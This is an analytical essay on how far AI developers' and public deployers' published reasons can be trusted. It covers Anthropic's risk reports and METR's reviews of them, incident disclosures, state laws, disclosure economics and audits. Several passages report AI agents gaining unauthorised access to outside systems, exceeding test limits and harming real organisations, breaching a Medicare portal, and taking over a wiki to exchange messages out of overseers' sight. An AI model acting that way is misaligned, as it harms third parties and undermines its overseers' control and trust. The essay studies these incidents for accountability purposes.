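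The evidence on finding flaws doesn't separate the model's skill from the money spent on the search, though it looked just as impressive at first. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and companies that spend far more on looking for flaws will find more of them even with an older model. A fair test would give an older model the same budget and software.

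Other evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws are that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

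Someone who read only Anthropic's announcement would have correctly believed that Mythos was much better at exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI also concluded that if such a model were widely available, software makers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. But the reader would have been wrong to assume an equally clear leap in finding flaws. A small company that assumed this might have put off checking its software until a model like Mythos became public, even though criminals could already have found many of the same flaws with older models.

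People who dismissed the announcement as marketing would have been further from the truth. Some cited tests in which Mythos Preview did about as well as GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI found that some of those tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and that others were too easy for both models to show much difference. Figures cited by critics can therefore mislead people as easily as figures published by a company.

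Epoch AI's check was only partly independent, because some of the scores came from Anthropic, including results on a test the company had designed. The check also came two months after the announcement and two days after Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5. Confirming the model's ability doesn't settle whether the restriction was wise, because organisations outside Project Glasswing also had software to defend and had to do without the model.

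### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published outside reviews of its risk reports since a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible." The company also released an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have spread through a model's behaviour unnoticed, and that its precautions would probably limit much of the harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

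The report contains plenty of bad news besides the higher misalignment rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights other admissions, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

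METR reviewed parts of both 2026 reports. In May, METR (2026) assessed the February report's argument about automated research and development (R&D), in which AI does the work of human researchers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's argument about misalignment. METR then published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November.

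| Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| February: risk from automated R&D is very low | Agreed | The evidence in the report doesn't establish this |
| August: risk from misalignment is low | Tended to agree | The report is "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| August: risk from automated R&D is low | Agreed | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

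A reader who believed Anthropic would have agreed with METR about the level of risk every time, but she could still have been wrong about why the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Anthropic had also argued partly from limited abilities, but it spent about 9 pages on hidden abilities and 27 on misalignment and precautions.

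The reason the risk was low affects what she should expect from the next model. Good safeguards might keep working as models improve, but if the risk was low because the model's abilities were limited, that protection will weaken as models become more capable, and she shouldn't apply August's rating to a model released the following spring.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. How much a "low" rating should reassure a reader depends on how often the methods miss a high risk, which she can't tell from the rating itself. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low, and the methods give a "low" rating in 95% of cases where it is. If they also give that rating in 70% of cases where the risk is high, her confidence should rise only to about 84%. If they do so in just 10% of those cases, it should rise to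 about 97%.

She also could not have discovered one of the problems by reading more carefully, because the evidence for it was in examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The February report had a smaller mistake that outsiders couldn't see. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's sample size and framing. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

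METR's reviews can also improve the public record. After the May review, METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage and expected the public version to become more like the later one.

Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

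Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to deserve that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He says an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

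METR has criticised Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes. But Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, although it made no redactions. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

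More access won't fully solve the problem if the claims are hard to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. For instance, when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether the model is well aligned or has learned during training to do well on such tests.

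METR's agreement is therefore useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic's assessment is correct. All three reviews also supported Anthropic's overall rating, so they can't show whether readers would recognise an unsound risk report.

### Disclosure after incidents

Companies also publish accounts of what went wrong. These let people check earlier reassurances, but the first account may be incomplete. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had internet access by mistake. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts for such cases.

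Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, had the company's Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious. Preparing for an outside check thus exposed the gap before METR had read the new material.

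Anthropic also had to revise its explanation. It had written to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says the company later retreated from this claim, and reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better. Someone who accepted the letter would have had the basic facts right but might have been too confident about what caused the incidents.

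The public could learn of another incident without relying on Anthropic, because AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a security test and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs, with Anthropic's safeguards for general releases switched off. Anthropic published its own analysis in October alongside an independent report.

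By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Not all of its disclosures were prompt. In one case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. Moody (2026) says in Techdirt that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

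People can't judge how safe OpenAI's agents are from the number 19 alone. They would also need to know how many tasks the agents did and how thoroughly the company searched for problems. If two companies each had 100 incidents, and one found and published 19 while the other found and published 3, the company that searched harder would look about six times worse.

Late disclosure can also keep a deployment's problems from the people best placed to respond. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the government couldn't investigate the breach or consider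 it when judging OpenAI.

*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Painter, METR's president, similarly told senators that policymakers need reliable, factual information about how AI systems have behaved.

Outside evaluators get some of this information by talking to a company's staff. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

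The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. All three feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These statements don't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what employees share, even with an evaluator it has invited in, but it can also use such rules to hide problems. Either way, other employees may become more cautious with evaluators. If they do, a later review might contain fewer criticisms only because METR had learned less.

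### What the law requires

New laws make some of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Both laws treat a developer as large if its annual revenue is over $500 million.

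The California and New York laws also penalise false statements. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers to misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can sue over false statements, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

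A fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, although the bad publicity might cost it more. California also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover Anthropic's miscounted survey answer if it was an honest mistake. The ban does more to deter lies than to stop companies drawing strong conclusions from weak evidence, which was METR's more common complaint.

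Illinois addresses this weakness more directly. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, so the requirement provides no check on companies' disclosures before then.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators learn more than the public does. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers risk these fines if they answer the Commission's requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This could indirectly make public trust more accurate if the Commission acts on what it learns and people hear about it.

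The American laws would not cover the city's benefits tool, because they deal with the most powerful models and the most serious risks. The AI Act classes tools that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027.

### Government registers and their readers

Governments' own registers have had large gaps. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools and explain why they use them. The government made it mandatory for its departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), found that only 33 records had been published by January 2025.

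The Netherlands Court of Audit compared the country's algorithm register with what government bodies told it privately. Its report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), found that they were using or testing 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. Registration wasn't yet legally required. The register may be more complete now, but at the time a claimant who searched it and found nothing couldn't conclude that no AI had handled her claim.

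A missing entry also leaves people without the reasons they would need to judge the tool. If offices mostly register the tools they are proud of, someone who reads every entry will think government AI is better than it is, even if all the entries are true.

The number of entries doesn't show whether anyone reads them. The close readers who wrote about Anthropic's August report were mostly specialists, such as METR's evaluators and bloggers who follow AI or computer security. Most other people would depend on someone else's summary, and a summary that gave only the "low" rating would leave out METR's reason for agreeing with it.

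None of the experiments on how people respond to AI disclosures gave members of the public a real system card, risk report or register entry and measured how their trust changed. Henning and Langenbach used sample letters from public offices, Wuttke and colleagues used short descriptions, and others used mock tools or fictional companies. A researcher could run such a test with the documents METR has reviewed, giving some people Anthropic's summary alone and others the same summary with METR's criticisms. She could then ask both groups how dangerous the models are, what keeps the risk low, and whether they would expect the same of a more capable model.

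## What stops an unsafe deployer from giving equally convincing reasons?

Published reasons can help people tell safe deployers from unsafe ones only if unsafe deployers find them harder to give. Anyone can write that a tool is safe, but an unsafe deployer will find it harder to produce good test results that outsiders can verify, or to make a promise that would expose it to large losses if the tool fails. These obstacles work only if someone checks, and checkers can be careless or have their own interests.

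### Cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. A city with a bad benefits tool can write "We take the safety of claimants seriously" as easily as a city with a good one, so the sentence shouldn't change a careful reader's mind. Cheap talk can still inform a listener who wants the same thing as the speaker. For example, a caseworker who warns a colleague that the tool misreads handwritten leases has no reason to mislead her.

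A verifiable disclosure is a statement that readers, or someone acting for them, can check against the facts. A city that opens its trial records to outside statisticians can't easily misreport its error rate, though it can still publish nothing.

A costly signal is an action that would be worse for an untrustworthy deployer than for a trustworthy one. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes credible signals as commitments that anyone who breaks them would lose political standing, reputation or money over. Suppose two cities each handle 10,000 honest claims a year. The first city's tool wrongly delays 4% of them, and the second city's delays 12%. A promise to pay £500 for each wrongful delay would cost the first city £200,000 and the second £600,000. If residents' acceptance is worth £400,000 to either city, only the first gains by making the promise. If it is worth £1 million,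 both gain, and the promise no longer helps residents tell which tool is better.

An expensive signal doesn't necessarily distinguish a safe deployer from an unsafe one. An advertising campaign costs both cities the same, so it reveals little about their tools. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. It also raises the question of how a signal's meaning changes once people have an incentive to abuse it.

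### Why silence should be informative

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how verifiable disclosure could force even bad sellers to reveal their quality. Suppose four deployers have safety levels from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each knows its own level, can prove it at no cost and wants the public to think it as safe as possible. They can stay silent but can't lie.

| What the public takes silence to mean | Who gains by disclosing |
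|---|---|
| 2.5, the average of all four | Deployers 3 and 4 |
| 1.5, the average of deployers 1 and 2 | Deployer 2 |
| 1, the only level left | Nobody |

The public ends up knowing every deployer's level, even though no law required disclosure and deployer 1 disclosed nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

Full disclosure breaks down if part of the public keeps reading silence as average. Suppose 70% of people always take silence to mean 2.5, and deployers care about their average rating. A level-2 deployer would get a rating of 2 if it disclosed. It stays silent because that earns it at least 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.05, even if everyone else assumes the worst. The inattentive 70% therefore also leave the attentive 30% less well informed, because attentive readers can no longer tell whether a silent deployer is at level 1 or 2. They take silence to mean 1.5, and both silent deployers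 get an average rating of 2.2.

With these numbers, deployer 2 is sure to stay silent if more than two-thirds of the public reads silence as average. Deployer 1 gains from silence even if far fewer people do. If only 20% did and deployer 2 disclosed, deployer 1 would get a rating of 1.3 by staying silent, instead of 1 by disclosing.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found much the same failure in a laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it only when it was favourable. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other players to respond, and on average they predicted this accurately. Many of those other players were not suspicious enough of non-disclosure unless they got repeated feedback. Residents rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them later what an unpublished error rate was.

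Unravelling also depends on deployers knowing how safe their tools are. If some cities have never tested theirs, a city with a bad result can stay silent and look like one that never tested. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, show that a profit-maximising certifier may prefer a market like this, in which some sellers learn their quality and others don't. A regulator who wanted the public to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would then get certified and buyers could infer more from a missing certificate.

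### Website privacy seals

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether the seals identified trustworthy sites. He compared the membership lists of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with ratings of about half a million popular sites from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the sites' downloads to look for spyware.

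| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal (about 38 in every 10,000, compared with 17). Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but visitors were wrong to trust a site more because it had one.

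TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' assessments of themselves, and it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Untrustworthy sites could therefore use the seal to look respectable easily. By Edelman's measure, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. He suggests that later members exploited the reputation the first members had given the seal, though he had to judge those first members by how they behaved years later.

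TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true even if its members were worse than other sites, because less trustworthy sites may have been more likely to apply. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman, measured something different from TRUSTe. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site behaved well in general, and the result held when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

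### Disclosed conflicts of interest

A developer that publishes reasons for releasing its own model profits if people believe them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that making advisers disclose such interests can leave people worse off, even though disclosure is meant to help people allow for those interests.

Cain's dissertation of the same name reports two of their experiments in detail. In the first, 147 students either estimated the value of jars of coins or advised the estimators after seeing the jars more closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, while some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers recommended values $3.32 above their private estimates when their conflict of interest was secret, and $7.10 above when they knew the estimator would learn about it. Estimators earned $1.59 a round without disclosure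 and $1.25 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

People generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. The second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of local houses. Advisers saw tax valuations and recent sale prices that the estimators did not see. When disclosure was required, advisers had to write by hand how they were paid.

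| Average per house | Paid for accuracy, disclosed | Paid for high estimates, secret | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice above adviser's own estimate | $3,840 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Amount estimators took off the advice | $805 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Estimators' pay | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made estimators more suspicious of advisers who had a conflict of interest. They discounted the advice by about $14,400 more when they knew about the conflict, but the advisers had raised their advice by about $19,300. Measuring only the estimators' suspicion would have made disclosure look like a success. Cain and his colleagues think some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, while others felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

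The same could happen with deployment reasoning if a company responds to sceptical readers by overstating its case. Disclosing that AI companies want to sell their models would change less, though, because most people already know it. Competition might also restrain exaggeration. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* suggests that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but a claimant who can't take her claim to another city doesn't have that protection.

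A warning about an adviser's motives can lower trust in good advice as well as bad. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, point out that earlier studies often tested disclosure together with poor advice. They ran six experiments with 1,766 people in which the advice was good, and they describe a "disclosure penalty" for advisers who still had to reveal a conflict of interest.

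### O'Neill's case for checkable information

Onora O'Neill argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that we should aim for trustworthy institutions and evidence that lets people recognise them, rather than more trust or more information. People place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and have some way to test whether that source is honest and reliable. Publishing more documents may not help them do either.

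In her view, the main threat to trust is deception, not secrecy. A patient can trust a doctor who keeps many things private, while an organisation can publish thousands of pages and still mislead people. Openness can even encourage evasion, because people who know that everything they write will become public may write what is bland instead of what is true.

She also doubts that detailed targets make institutions more trustworthy. Officials choose indicators partly because they are easy to measure, and institutions then work towards them. A school may choose an easier exam board to improve its results. She prefers what she calls intelligent accountability, in which an institution explains its successes and failures to independent people who have the time and experience to judge them.

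O'Neill's historical evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She notes that reported trust fell while transparency grew, but she also doubts the polls, because people who say they distrust hospitals still complain when their operations are late. Even if trust did fall, people may have trusted too much before. These objections don't affect her point about checking. If a city publishes a 4% error rate without the trial records, residents have more information but no better way to check whether the rate is correct.

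### Independent audits

The privacy seals offer some evidence that a seal is more informative when the audit behind it is careful. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe, and a smaller share of its members were untrustworthy. But only 3 of its 287 members were untrustworthy compared with about 7 at the average rate, and that difference was not statistically significant once Edelman allowed for the sites' popularity and type. Careful checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and later closed the scheme to new applicants.

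Auditors can become too close to the organisations they audit, a problem economists call capture. Both certifiers took fees from the sites they certified, so refusing a site cost them money. The energy company Enron overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose this. Cain notes that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often with the same clients.

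Having someone else pay doesn't fully solve the problem. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that certification can reveal more when sellers pay for it, because buyers also learn from a seller's decision not to get certified. Edelman suggests publishing the complaints certifiers receive and making certifiers liable for careless approvals. A regulator could also test auditors by giving them systems with known faults and counting how many they pass.

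### Comparison on a common test

SiteAdvisor exposed the weakness of TRUSTe's seal by running the same tests on every site, including those that hadn't asked to be tested. A common test for benefits tools would likewise stop cities from choosing the trial that made their tool look best, and residents wouldn't have to work out what a missing result meant. People might well use the results, since accuracy mattered to the participants who compared systems in Horvath and colleagues' experiment.

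Deployers can learn to do well on a test without getting better at the job, as O'Neill's schools did. If the test counted only wrongful delays, a city could get a perfect score by approving every claim. A tool could also look worse because its city has more tenants with irregular incomes, which make claims harder to assess. Testers can reduce these problems by also counting the false claims each tool fails to catch, and by giving every tool the same claims, some of which they keep secret until the test.

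### Commitments made in advance

Before a trial begins, a city could publish which claims it will include, when it will release the results and what error rate would make it drop the tool. Otherwise, it could run five trials and report only the best one, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example chose the investigation that suited him. Publishing these details would also give residents a specific reason to be suspicious if the city promised results by 1 June and released nothing.

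The commitment must be one that a bad tool would probably break. Almost any city could easily keep a promise to drop the tool if it delays more than 30% of honest claims, and a promise to act on "unacceptable" errors lets the city decide what is acceptable. A city might also rewrite its promise just before breaking it. Outsiders can catch this if they keep dated copies, but there is little evidence on whether ordinary residents would notice.

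### Penalties for false statements

Penalties can bring unverifiable claims closer to verifiable disclosure, because they give a deployer a reason not to lie even when most readers can't check. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses an experiment by Church and Kuang in which disclosure reduced bias when investors could punish advisers for bad advice. But in that experiment, advisers who gave bad advice were always punished if the investor requested it. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure worked when advisers had reputations and the people they advised got feedback, but Cain and Banker object that this feedback often made it obvious that an adviser had lied.

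A fine of $1 million with a 5% chance of conviction has an expected cost of $50,000, so a company that cared only about money might still lie if it expected to gain more than that. Cain and Banker stress that much biased advice is sincere. A manager who wants to release a model may honestly read an ambiguous test as reassuring, and a law against lying would not change her mind. Heavy penalties could also lead companies to replace precise claims with vague ones that nobody can prove false.

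Officials with legal powers can uncover what a private certifier misses. In 2004 the privacy certifier TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later sued Gratis, and the case revealed that it had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

### Journalists and experts who read for the public

Evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI already check some AI companies' claims for the public, and journalists could do the same for a city's trial report. Norris's comparison of open and closed societies is consistent with the idea that independent reporting helps make public trust more accurate, though open societies differ from closed ones in many other ways.

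People who rely on an intermediary have to judge the intermediary instead of the deployer. In *Getting to Trustworthiness (but Not Necessarily to Trust)*, Norton draws on the political scientist Russell Hardin's view that trust depends on motives and competence, and finds reasons to doubt the news media on both. News organisations need attention to survive financially, which can reward exaggeration. Some audiences also trust outlets that confirm their identity more than outlets that correct them. Experts have failed too. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares, and many investment banks were seeking business from the companies their analysts rated.

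Agreement among several intermediaries offers little reassurance if they all copied the same press release. O'Neill points out that reading more newspapers doesn't by itself make a claim more credible. Norton supports a proposal that journalists should care more about letting readers verify a story, for instance by sharing the underlying documents, than about appearing neutral. Few readers would check everything, but a resident who checks two of a newspaper's claims about the benefits tool against the city's records and finds both correct has some reason to trust the claims she hasn't checked.
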